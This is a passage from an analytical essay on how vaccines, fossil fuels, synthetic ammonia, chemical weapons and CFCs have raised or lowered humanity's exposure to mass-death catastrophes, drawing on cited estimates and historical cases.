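Estimates of the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines vary widely. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a transmission model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They then reran the epidemic without vaccines, keeping each country's underlying level of transmission the same. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year when they fitted the model to reported deaths, and 19.8 million when they used excess deaths.

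In *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024) estimated that vaccines saved 2.5 million lives over almost four years, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million when they varied one assumption at a time. They multiplied four numbers for each age group: its population, the share who would have caught the virus without vaccines, the share of those infected who would have died, and the effectiveness of the vaccine. For example, 469 million people aged 70 or over lived outside care homes, and about 46% of them had a vaccine dose before any infection. If 20% of this vaccinated group would have caught the virus by November 2021 without vaccines, and 1.8% of those infected would have died, there would have been about 780,000 deaths. The researchers estimated that vaccines prevented about 540,000 of them.

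For the period before the Omicron variant took over in late 2021, the two methods give 14.4 million and about 1.1 million deaths averted. Benjamin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the higher estimate, say it differs from other global studies partly because it uses excess deaths and includes people protected indirectly by the vaccination of those around them. Neither factor can explain most of the gap between the two figures here, because the 14.4 million is already based on reported deaths, and direct protection accounts for 79% of the 19.8 million estimated from excess deaths. The main difference must be in how many people would have caught the virus and how many of those would have died. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute the gap to high assumed fatality rates and vaccine effectiveness, and to the unreliability of such models.

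Both estimates have serious problems. In the no-vaccine world of Watson and colleagues, 31.4 million people die in a year, roughly nine times the excess that WHO's figures imply for 2020. Governments and families would almost certainly have taken more precautions in the face of such a toll, so 19.8 million is probably too high. (The extra precautions would have had large costs of their own.)

The lower estimate is hard to reconcile with regional studies that Ioannidis and colleagues cite. One estimates that vaccines saved 1.6 million lives in 34 European countries and territories, and another that they saved 1.2 million in Latin America and the Caribbean. Together these exceed 2.5 million, without counting the United States, India or China. The true figure is probably several million or more, but the evidence does not support a more precise estimate.

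In the first year of Covid-19, protection came from distancing, isolation and ordinary hospital care. A virus that spread as easily but killed ten times as many of those it infected could have caused a disaster before any vaccine was ready. But people would have been more careful, so the death toll would probably have been less than ten times as high.

### Weapons, accidents and engineered pathogens

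The science behind vaccines also helped states make weapons. Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China during the 1930s and 1940s, and Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union later had their own programs. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them but included no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its program. It had proposed the smallpox eradication campaign in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine, but its weapons program produced smallpox virus as a weapon, according to former Soviet officials.

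Accidents have killed more people than these later programs are known to have killed deliberately. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The toll stayed small because anthrax rarely spreads between people. The last person to die of smallpox caught it in 1978 in a building in Birmingham, England, that housed a laboratory working on the virus.

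The 1977 influenza outbreak was far larger. The virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, although influenza viruses normally change a great deal in 25 years, so it had probably been stored frozen. Researchers still disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory or came from a vaccine trial that went wrong, but either origin would make the outbreak a product of research. A common estimate is 700,000 deaths, just short of a mass-death event. The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. If it came from a laboratory, that one accident killed slightly more people than even the highest estimate of the number saved by vaccines during the pandemic.

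Deliberately altered pathogens could be worse than natural ones. Natural selection favors germs that spread, whether or not they kill, while a person who wanted to cause harm could look for germs that do both. This is difficult, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempts to use anthrax in the 1990s despite having money and trained scientists. But as biological methods become cheaper and easier, more people will be able to try. Forecasts of engineered pandemics vary widely, and economists have begun to model whether the benefits of faster science outweigh this added danger.

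The historical severity curve is of little use for estimating the risk of engineered epidemics, because it contains none. Some possible dangers have no natural counterpart. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work toward "mirror" bacteria, synthetic organisms that nobody had yet made and that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize.

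## How industrialization and fossil fuels changed exposure to catastrophe

Vaccines, cyclone shelters and relief trains cost money, and for two centuries most of that money has come from economies that run on coal, oil and gas. People have also warmed the planet by about 1.4°C, largely by burning those fuels. Because the protection came early and much of the harm is still to come, any estimate of the net effect depends heavily on the period it covers.

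### What cheap energy made possible

Before coal, heat came from wood, and motion came from muscles, wind and water. Land that could have grown food had to supply fuel and fodder instead. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal burned in England and Wales in 1850 would have taken about 48 million acres of woodland, more than the combined area of both countries. Coal removed the limit that land had set on energy use. World output per person has grown roughly fourteenfold since 1820, according to estimates from the Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes. Fossil fuels helped drive that growth and still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

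Cheap energy made people less vulnerable mainly through what they built with it. Coal-fired furnaces and kilns made steel and cement cheap enough for flood barriers, large bridges and apartment blocks that can survive an earthquake. Refrigeration kept food and vaccines from spoiling. Governments of rich countries spent around a tenth of national income in 1900. They now spend 40% or more of a far larger income, so they can pay for relief that earlier states could not.

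The best evidence on railways comes from British India. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson compared districts before and after a line reached them between 1861 and 1930, and found that failed rains caused much less severe famine once a district had a railway. But railways did not always prevent famine. During the famine of 1876–78, the colonial government let grain exports continue, and merchants used the new lines to ship food out of hungry districts.

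### Armies of millions

In 1812 Napoleon took about 600,000 men into Russia and lost most of them, many to hunger, cold and disease, because horse-drawn wagons could not supply so large an army. In 1870 railways carried 462,000 German soldiers to the French frontier in 18 days. By the First World War, states could mobilize some 65 million men and keep them fed and armed for years. British guns fired about 1.5 million shells in the week before the infantry attacked on the Somme in 1916, a quantity that only mass production could supply.

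Industry therefore raised the number of people a war could kill before one side ran out of food or ammunition. But wars could also have enormous death tolls with very little industry. The Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–64) killed 20 million people or more, mostly through famine and disease. Industry more clearly increased the speed and reach of war, since industrial states could fight on several continents at once.

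### Why the danger arrives late

Someone who burns a tonne of coal gets the benefit immediately, but part of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for thousands of years. The 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by Allan, Arias and colleagues, reports that land and ocean absorb about 56% of each year's emissions. The rest builds up in the air.

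Warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total that people have ever emitted. Open Risk Manual's *Transient Climate Response to Cumulative CO2 Emissions* gives the IPCC's best estimate, 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C:

added warming = 0.45°C × (added emissions in billion tonnes ÷ 1,000)

People will emit 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That adds about 0.02°C of warming, too little for anyone to notice, but ten years at the same rate would add 0.19°C. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and its recent pace at 0.27°C per decade. This pace is faster than CO2 alone would cause because methane and other gases add to the warming, and the air now holds fewer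 of the polluting particles that reflect sunlight. Reducing this pollution saves lives but also removes some of its cooling effect.

Ending emissions would roughly stop the warming from carbon dioxide but not reverse it. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) says that undoing each 0.1°C would mean removing about five years' worth of current emissions. The lowest path that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) still considers possible peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. It requires removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, according to UNEP's summary as reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That is more than seven years of current emissions. New removal technologies, which exclude tree planting, currently remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in half an hour, according to the Global Carbon Project.

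Sea level responds even more slowly. It rose 0.20 meters between 1901 and 2018, and Allan and colleagues find that the rate increased from 1.3 millimeters a year before 1971 to 3.7 after 2006. The IPCC expects a rise of 2 to 6 meters over the next 2,000 years if warming peaks at 2°C, because ice sheets melt slowly. Flood danger will therefore keep growing for many generations after people stop burning fossil fuels. Disaster deaths have fallen so far with most of the benefit of the fuel already burned, but only part of the harm, included in the record.

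### How much warming to expect

UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming this century on current policies, and more afterwards, according to UN News' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026). It projects 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and continue with similar efforts. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C in 2100 on current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. These projections are slightly worse than those of a year ago, but when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 the outlook was 3 to 3.5°C, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025).

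A rough calculation gives almost the same answer. If carbon dioxide emissions stayed at 43.3 billion tonnes a year from 2026 through 2100, they would total about 3,250 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C of warming per thousand billion tonnes, that would add 1.5°C to the 1.37°C reached in 2025, for a total of about 2.8°C. The likely range for warming per tonne gives 2.2 to 3.4°C. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation ignores methane and changes in air pollution, but it does show that today's policies amount to roughly constant emissions. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by only 0.3% a year in the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before.

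Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so:

eventual warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ pre-industrial concentration)

The atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide is now 54% above its pre-industrial level, which has about 0.62 times the warming effect of a doubling. If it stayed there, carbon dioxide alone would eventually cause 1.9°C of warming if climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling) is 3°C, and 3.1°C if it is 5°C. With high sensitivity, current policies could lead to perhaps 4°C of warming by 2100. Emissions policy alone can't rule this out, because part of the uncertainty is about how the planet responds.

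Tipping points are thresholds beyond which a change keeps itself going. A 2022 review in *Science* by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues placed the thresholds for losing the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets at around 1.5°C of warming, although the melting would take centuries to millennia. The Atlantic circulation that warms Europe could collapse within decades of crossing its threshold, but the review's central estimate of that threshold was 4°C. The most extreme proposed tipping point comes from a 2019 model in which low ocean clouds break up above about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, adding 8°C of warming. The concentration is now 428 parts per million and would take about 300 years to reach that level at its recent growth of 2.6 a year. The thresholds closest to current conditions therefore mostly lead to slow damage, while faster and more extreme changes would probably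 need much more warming.

Crop failure is the most plausible way for warming to cause a large, sudden disaster. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Andrew Hultgren and colleagues estimated that each degree of warming cuts world food production by about 4.4% of recommended calorie intake per person. Warming from 1.4 to 2.8°C would then cut production by about 6% of that intake. Better seeds and farming could easily make up for that loss over 75 years. The greater danger is that several major exporters lose their crops in the same year, a risk that average losses do little to measure. Allan and colleagues note that heatwaves and droughts already coincide more often than they did in the 1950s.

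### Deaths from heat and cold

In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), R. Daniel Bressler added temperature-related deaths to a standard economic model of climate change. He combined published studies into a curve linking temperature to death rates, then ran the model with and without a little extra carbon dioxide in 2020. In the central case, every 4,434 extra tonnes, about the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans, caused one additional death by 2100. Total excess deaths from climate change came to 83 million. In the low estimate, extra emissions saved lives on balance.

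Bressler's central case assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100, well above current projections. Limiting warming to 2.4°C prevented 74 million of the deaths in the model, so the total depends heavily on how much warming is assumed. The estimate also covers only temperature-related deaths and leaves out floods, crop failures and wars, which are the most likely ways for warming to cause a catastrophe.

Cold currently kills more people than heat. In a 2021 paper in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, Qi Zhao and colleagues matched daily deaths to temperatures in 750 places and extended the results to the whole world. They attributed about 4.6 million deaths a year to cold and 0.5 million to heat between 2000 and 2019. Over those two decades, the share of deaths due to cold fell by more than the share due to heat rose. This suggests that warming may so far have reduced temperature deaths overall, though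 the data from Africa are limited and some winter deaths would happen even in milder winters.

That balance changes with more warming. Tamma Carleton and colleagues (2022) used death records from 40 countries and let the effect of temperature vary with income and usual climate, since rich people can buy air conditioning and people in hot places are used to heat. They subtracted the cold deaths that warming prevents. In a scenario of very high emissions, the net effect in 2100 was:

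| What the estimate includes | Extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Today's vulnerability to heat and cold | 221 |
| Protection from higher incomes | 104 |
| Higher incomes and adaptation to a hotter climate | 73 |

Higher incomes alone would prevent over half of the projected deaths from warming. This is probably the best quantitative support for the view that wealth protects people from warming, but even with that protection, about 7 million people would die each year in a world of 10 billion. The scenario assumes emissions far above the current path, so the actual number should be much lower. Even in Europe, where cold weather is common, Pierre Masselot and colleagues (2025) found that extra heat deaths would outnumber the cold deaths avoided. They projected that without more adaptation, high emissions would cause about 2.3 million additional deaths in 854 cities by 2099.

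None of these estimates amounts to a global catastrophe, which would require about 160 million deaths a year for five years. Bressler's estimate of 83 million deaths averages about one million a year. Heat deaths are mostly a chronic harm, but a single summer can be very deadly. Climate Action Tracker puts the European toll for 2026 at more than 50,000.

### The dispute over worst cases

In "Climate Endgame" (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. Some would be direct effects of heat. About 30 million people live where the average annual temperature exceeds 29°C, and with high emissions and rapid population growth that could rise to 2 billion by 2070. But the paper puts more weight on indirect effects. Warming could contribute to wars and epidemics, and could leave societies too weak to recover from another disaster. Technical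 fixes are also a concern. If governments came to rely on spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, decades of suppressed warming would arrive within a few years.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. He finds no known mechanism by which warming would kill everyone, and most of that probability reflects what remains unknown. Fellow philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that even 15°C of warming would not pass the lethal limits for crops in most regions. This makes extinction from heat alone very unlikely, but the farms and trade that feed eight billion people could fail even where crops can survive.

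These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ord and MacAskill mainly ask whether warming could end humanity directly, while Kemp and colleagues also consider the loss of a tenth or a quarter of the population. Both sides accept that warming can make other risks worse. They differ more over how much weight to give chains of events that nobody can model well, such as a failed harvest that leads to export bans, then state collapse, then war between nuclear powers. Each step is possible, but multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps does not produce a reliable estimate for the whole chain.

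Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to Kemp and colleagues that climate research already gives too much attention to implausibly high emissions. They have a point, given how far projections have fallen since 2015, but high climate sensitivity could produce extreme warming even from moderate emissions. Ord's figure for extinction seems reasonable as a rough judgment. The probability of a global catastrophe must be higher, but no published method gives a number that deserves much confidence.

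### Whether the wealth outweighs the warming

The writer Alex Epstein makes the strongest case for fossil fuels in *Fossil Future* (2022). He credits machines that run on cheap energy for a fall of more than 90% in deaths from climate-related disasters over a century. Much of that fall reflects the high death toll of the drought famines of the 1920s, but he is probably right that cheap energy has so far reduced mass-death events overall. Storms and droughts now rarely kill a million people, even though the world is warmer.

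Fossil fuels explain only part of the fall in disaster deaths. Bangladesh cut its cyclone deaths while it was still poor and burned very little fuel per person, although it depended on satellites and materials from industrial economies. Copying an existing warning system takes far less energy than industrializing did, so past gains are weak evidence that burning more fossil fuel would protect people further.

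The answer also depends on the period. So far, the protection has almost certainly prevented more deaths than warming has caused. Whether that will still be true by 2100 is much less certain, because vulnerability to weather disasters is falling more slowly than before while warming continues. After that, people will still live with higher seas but may no longer need coal or oil.

The change in exposure also depends heavily on where people live. As of 2019, North America had produced 23% of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted and Europe 16%, according to *A scientific overview of climate change*, while the countries that emitted least are often the most vulnerable. The 5 to 10 centimeters of sea-level rise expected by 2050 could double flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. Europe's wealth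 protects people on a low-lying atoll only if Europeans pay for sea walls or let them move.

The claim that wealth outweighs warming is much weaker for a global catastrophe, because trade does little when harvests fail everywhere. Wealth still helps by paying for storage and irrigation, and by letting people eat grain that would have gone to livestock. But warming makes simultaneous harvest failures more likely, and nobody knows which effect is larger. MacAskill also worries that if civilization collapsed, survivors might need easily mined coal to industrialize again, and each generation leaves less of it.

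Much of the argument compares fossil-fueled growth with poverty, which is only one alternative. Suppose income per person had grown one percentage point a year more slowly since 1950. People today would have a little under half their current income. If fossil emissions had been lower in proportion, the world would have emitted about 600 billion tonnes less of the roughly 1,600 billion emitted since then, and avoided about 0.3°C of warming. Giving up about half of today's income to avoid 0.3°C of warming looks like a bad trade, especially for countries that were poor in 1950. Many of them would have faced the cyclones and droughts of later decades with fewer roads, clinics and shelters.

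Replacing a little over a third of fossil fuel with clean energy over the same years would have avoided about as much warming. If the clean energy had cost no more, incomes would have been about the same, and many of the people who died from air pollution would have lived longer. But solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, compared with well under $1 now. Governments could have brought some of that fall forward by paying for research and large-scale production sooner, and nuclear power and dams were already available. Britain in 1800 had no comparable substitute for coal and would have industrialized much more slowly without it. The case that the protection required the warming is therefore good for the first century and a half of industrialization but much weaker for the last fifty years, when there were real alternatives.

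## Synthetic chemistry's effects through fertilizer, weapons and the ozone layer

Factories use natural gas to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, the raw material for nitrogen fertilizer and most military explosives. The chemical industry also made poison gas for armies, and refrigerants that destroyed part of the ozone layer. Governments have almost eliminated poison gas and those refrigerants. They have never seriously tried to give up explosives, and they could not give up synthetic fertilizer without causing mass hunger.

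### Ammonia and the food supply

Air is 78% nitrogen, but plants can't use it in that form because a very strong bond holds the two atoms of each molecule together. Certain bacteria can break the bond, including those in the roots of beans and clover. Farmers in the 19th century added nitrogen to their soil by growing these crops and by spreading manure, Peruvian bird droppings and Chilean saltpeter. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the supply would run short within decades and that wheat-eating countries would go hungry.

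The German chemist Fritz Haber patented a solution in 1908. His process combines nitrogen with hydrogen over an iron catalyst at high temperature and pressure:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch scaled it up, and the first large plant opened in 1913. Most plants now get their hydrogen from natural gas.

*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that Haber–Bosch nitrogen fed 48% of humanity in 2008, up from 44% in 2000. The estimate compares actual harvests with those expected without the process, assuming that other improvements would have raised farm productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. One hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. If better seeds and machines alone had added 20%, a hectare would have supported about 2.3 people in 2008, so synthetic nitrogen accounts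 for the other 2.0, or 47%.

The 20% is an assumption. If other improvements had added 50% instead, fertilizer's share would fall to about a third. But "nearly half" seems about right, because other methods give similar figures. The energy historian Vaclav Smil put the share at about 40% at the end of the 20th century. In *Global nitrogen budgets in cereals* (2016), J. K. Ladha and colleagues tracked nitrogen in maize, rice and wheat over 50 years and found that fertilizer had supplied 48% of the nitrogen harvested.

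The estimate of four billion measures how many people now rely on ammonia factories continuing to run, not how many people ammonia saved from starvation. Without synthetic ammonia, people would have eaten less meat and plowed up more forest, and many of those now alive would never have been born. The process almost certainly prevented some famines by making harvests larger, but nobody can say how many.

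### How the dependence held up in shortages

Farmers have to keep reapplying nitrogen fertilizer because crops and rain remove most of it from the soil within a season or two. A long interruption in supply would therefore be dangerous, and there have been several short ones.

The largest disruption to fertilizer supply followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia was a leading exporter of both fertilizer and natural gas. Gas became so expensive that European companies shut down about 70% of their ammonia capacity at the worst point, and urea, the most common nitrogen fertilizer, reached nearly four times its 2019 price. Yet the world's cereal harvest fell by only 1 or 2%. Grain prices had risen too, so most farmers still found fertilizer worth buying. Using slightly less on heavily fertilized fields also reduces the yield only slightly. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa, who already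 used the least fertilizer, made some of the deepest cuts.

Sri Lanka's government banned synthetic fertilizers and pesticides in April 2021. It reversed the ban within months, but the next main rice harvest still fell by more than a third. Imported rice and foreign aid prevented a famine. In June 2025, Iran shut ammonia plants during its war with Israel, and Egyptian producers stopped work because Israel had cut off their gas. Fertilizer prices jumped, but the Egyptian plants restarted within weeks. About a third of the urea shipped by sea passes through the Strait of Hormuz, so a long closure there can reduce supplies to many importing countries at once.

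All these shocks left most of the world's ammonia plants running. *The fragile state of industrial agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) modeled a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, which would deprive farms of fertilizer, pesticides and working machinery. It estimated that yields of the main crops would fall by more than a third once stocks ran out. A war or a severe pandemic could cause such a loss, and because the loss would be worldwide, trade could not make up the shortfall.

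Farmers applied about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2005, but people ate only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in crops, meat and dairy, according to Erisman and colleagues. In an emergency, people could be fed with much less fertilizer if farmers spread it carefully and people ate less meat. In normal years, much of the excess ends up in rivers, where it feeds algal blooms, and in the air, where it adds to the particle pollution people breathe.

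### Explosives

Germany made its explosives from Chilean saltpeter until the British navy cut off the supply in 1914. Synthetic ammonia gave it a domestic replacement, and Erisman and colleagues think this prevented a quick Allied victory. That is plausible, although Germany also had a less efficient way of capturing nitrogen from the air.

"How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world" links the Haber-Bosch process directly to 100–150 million deaths in the armed conflicts of the 20th century. This is far too high an estimate of the deaths Haber's invention caused, because it is close to the entire death toll of the century's wars, including deaths from hunger, disease and rifle fire. Countries could also make explosives without synthetic ammonia. Britain fought the whole of the First World War on Chilean nitrate, including the bombardment on the Somme. The process made explosives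 cheaper and protected countries from blockade. It probably lengthened some wars, and the extra deaths could run to millions, but no one has a good way to calculate the number.

### Why gas killed fewer soldiers than shells

On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, with Haber supervising. By 1918 the armies had used about 124,000 tonnes of poison gases, which injured more than a million people and killed about 90,000. Gas caused about 1% of the war's military deaths, less than one death per tonne used. By most estimates, artillery caused more than half of all deaths in battle.

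Gas depended on the weather, and wind could thin it or blow it back. It also worked best against unprotected people, and within months the armies were issuing masks, whereas there was no equally cheap protection against shells. By the usual estimates, more than half of those killed by gas were Russians, whose army was slow to get good masks. In the terms of disaster research, gas was a terrifying hazard, but masks made soldiers so much less vulnerable that it caused relatively few deaths.

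Governments between the wars still expected bombers to gas whole cities, and Britain had issued about 38 million gas masks to civilians by 1939. Japan used gas in China, but the expected attacks on cities never came. The powers fighting in Europe kept their large stocks in reserve, mainly for fear of retaliation. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders wrongly believed that the Allies had them too.

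Although gas was a minor weapon against armies, its use against prisoners shows that chemicals can kill millions. Germany murdered about 2.7 million Jews at its killing centers, most of them with carbon monoxide or a commercial pesticide. The victims could neither flee nor protect themselves. German forces and their helpers also shot about two million Jews, so murder on this scale did not require gas, but it did require a state with complete control over its victims.

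Later attacks were much smaller, and the worst of them also struck unprotected people. Iraq killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. Syria's government killed between several hundred and 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in 2013, during a war in which other weapons killed several hundred thousand. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose attempts to use anthrax failed, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people.

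Accidents have been deadlier than most attacks. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas at night and exposed about half a million people. Estimates of the dead range from under 4,000 to more than 20,000. Bhopal is usually considered the worst industrial accident in history, but even 20,000 deaths is a fiftieth of the threshold for a mass-death event. The death toll from a single plant is limited because the plant holds a limited amount of poison and the gas thins as it spreads.

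### The chemical weapons treaties

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using chemical weapons but not owning them. Many countries reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice the protocol was closer to a promise not to use them first. It had no inspectors or penalties, and Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s despite having signed it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further. It bans making and owning chemical weapons, requires its 193 members to destroy their stocks, and gives the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons the right to inspect military sites and private chemical plants. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in July 2023. By then, members had destroyed about 72,000 tonnes under inspection.

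The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated only the stocks that states declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but continued to carry out chemical attacks. In March 2018, about five months after Russia officially finished destroying its declared stockpile, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that Britain traced to Russia. Small hidden stocks can still kill people, but far fewer than the arsenals of the Cold War could have. The convention has probably greatly reduced the size of the largest chemical attack a state could launch.

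### How a harmless gas destroyed ozone

Early refrigerators used gases that could poison a family if they leaked. Around 1928, Thomas Midgley developed a replacement, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. A speaker at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings explained that CFCs were attractive mainly because they were chemically stable and non-toxic. Companies later used them in spray cans and foam too.

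The stability turned out to be the problem. In the early 1970s the scientist James Lovelock measured one CFC in the air and found roughly as much of it as companies had ever made. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls that this result prompted the research he published with Mario Molina in 1974. They asked where the gas would eventually go. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down, so over decades it drifts up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then attacks ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms:

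Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine unchanged, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a more stable compound. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer and damages crops.

Several countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, based on a theory that CFCs destroy ozone. Concern then faded as revised calculations suggested an eventual loss of only a few percent. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by a third or more. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, describe this loss as far worse than anyone had forecast. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values,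 but the agency's software had flagged them as possible errors.

The models had left out Antarctic stratospheric clouds. Winds circling Antarctica trap air so cold that clouds form even in the dry stratosphere, according to the US ocean and weather agency, NOAA (2026). Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from its stable compounds, and when sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys the ozone within weeks.

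Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, just over two years after the British report and before scientists had settled the cause of the hole. The first version only required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Later amendments expanded this to a near-total ban and created a fund to help poorer countries comply.

### The world without the Montreal Protocol

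*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman et al., 2009) used a computer model of the atmosphere to simulate a future without the Montreal Protocol. In the simulation, ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year until 2065, reaching ten times their 1987 level. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By then, the summer sun in Washington would burn skin in about five minutes, and DNA-damaging radiation would be 650% stronger.

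In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Paul Young and colleagues (2021) added the effect on plants, which absorb less carbon dioxide when strong ultraviolet light stunts them. They estimated that without the protocol, this effect would have caused an extra 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming by the end of the century. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases and would have added about 1.7°C more. The estimate for plants is weakly supported because it is extrapolated from experiments with much smaller doses of ultraviolet light.

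Both simulations assume that nobody reacts for most of a century, even when people get sunburned within minutes, a weakness they share with models of COVID-19 without vaccines. Governments would surely have acted at some point, but CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so a treaty in 2010 would have left several generations with badly depleted ozone. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* is less speculative because it stops at the recent past. In its model, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

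It is much less clear how many people would have died without the treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that ozone protection will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. These deaths are a chronic harm because they are spread over so many years. If ozone loss could have caused a global catastrophe, it would have done so by making crops and fisheries fail. Neither simulation estimates the deaths from those failures, so the danger the treaty removed is of unknown but possibly enormous size.

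The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have come about a third of the way back down since 2000.

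The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, while NOAA ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years. Unusually strong polar winds explain the difference. The 2026 hole would have been even larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

The remaining threats come from exemptions and cheating. Companies may still use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these leaks are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade. In 2018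 scientists discovered that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012. Stations in Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the increase soon stopped. Many regions have no such stations, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that the treaty's members failed to agree in November 2026 on how to set up more.

### Why some products were easier to give up

Armies gave up gas because it was of little use. Against a masked enemy it slowed both sides down, and by the 1990s the countries with the largest stocks also had nuclear weapons. No treaty comparable to the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts ordinary explosives, which have killed far more people, because no army could fight without them. The Convention is therefore weak evidence that countries would surrender a weapon they considered decisive.

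Substitutes were the key to the ban on CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply and expected to sell the replacements, so it came to support international limits. Only a few dozen companies produced CFCs, which made compliance fairly easy to check. Many of the first replacements were strong greenhouse gases, and countries agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase those down too.

Nitrous oxide shows how much this mattered. It also destroys ozone, and it is now the most damaging ozone-depleting gas that people emit, yet the Montreal Protocol does not limit it. Much of it comes from nitrogen fertilizer and manure on some 600 million farms, and there is no replacement for nitrogen. The same governments, protecting the same ozone layer, banned the gas from a few factories and left the gas from the fields alone. (Nitrous oxide does its damage more slowly, which also makes it easier to ignore.)

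### Chlorine instead of bromine

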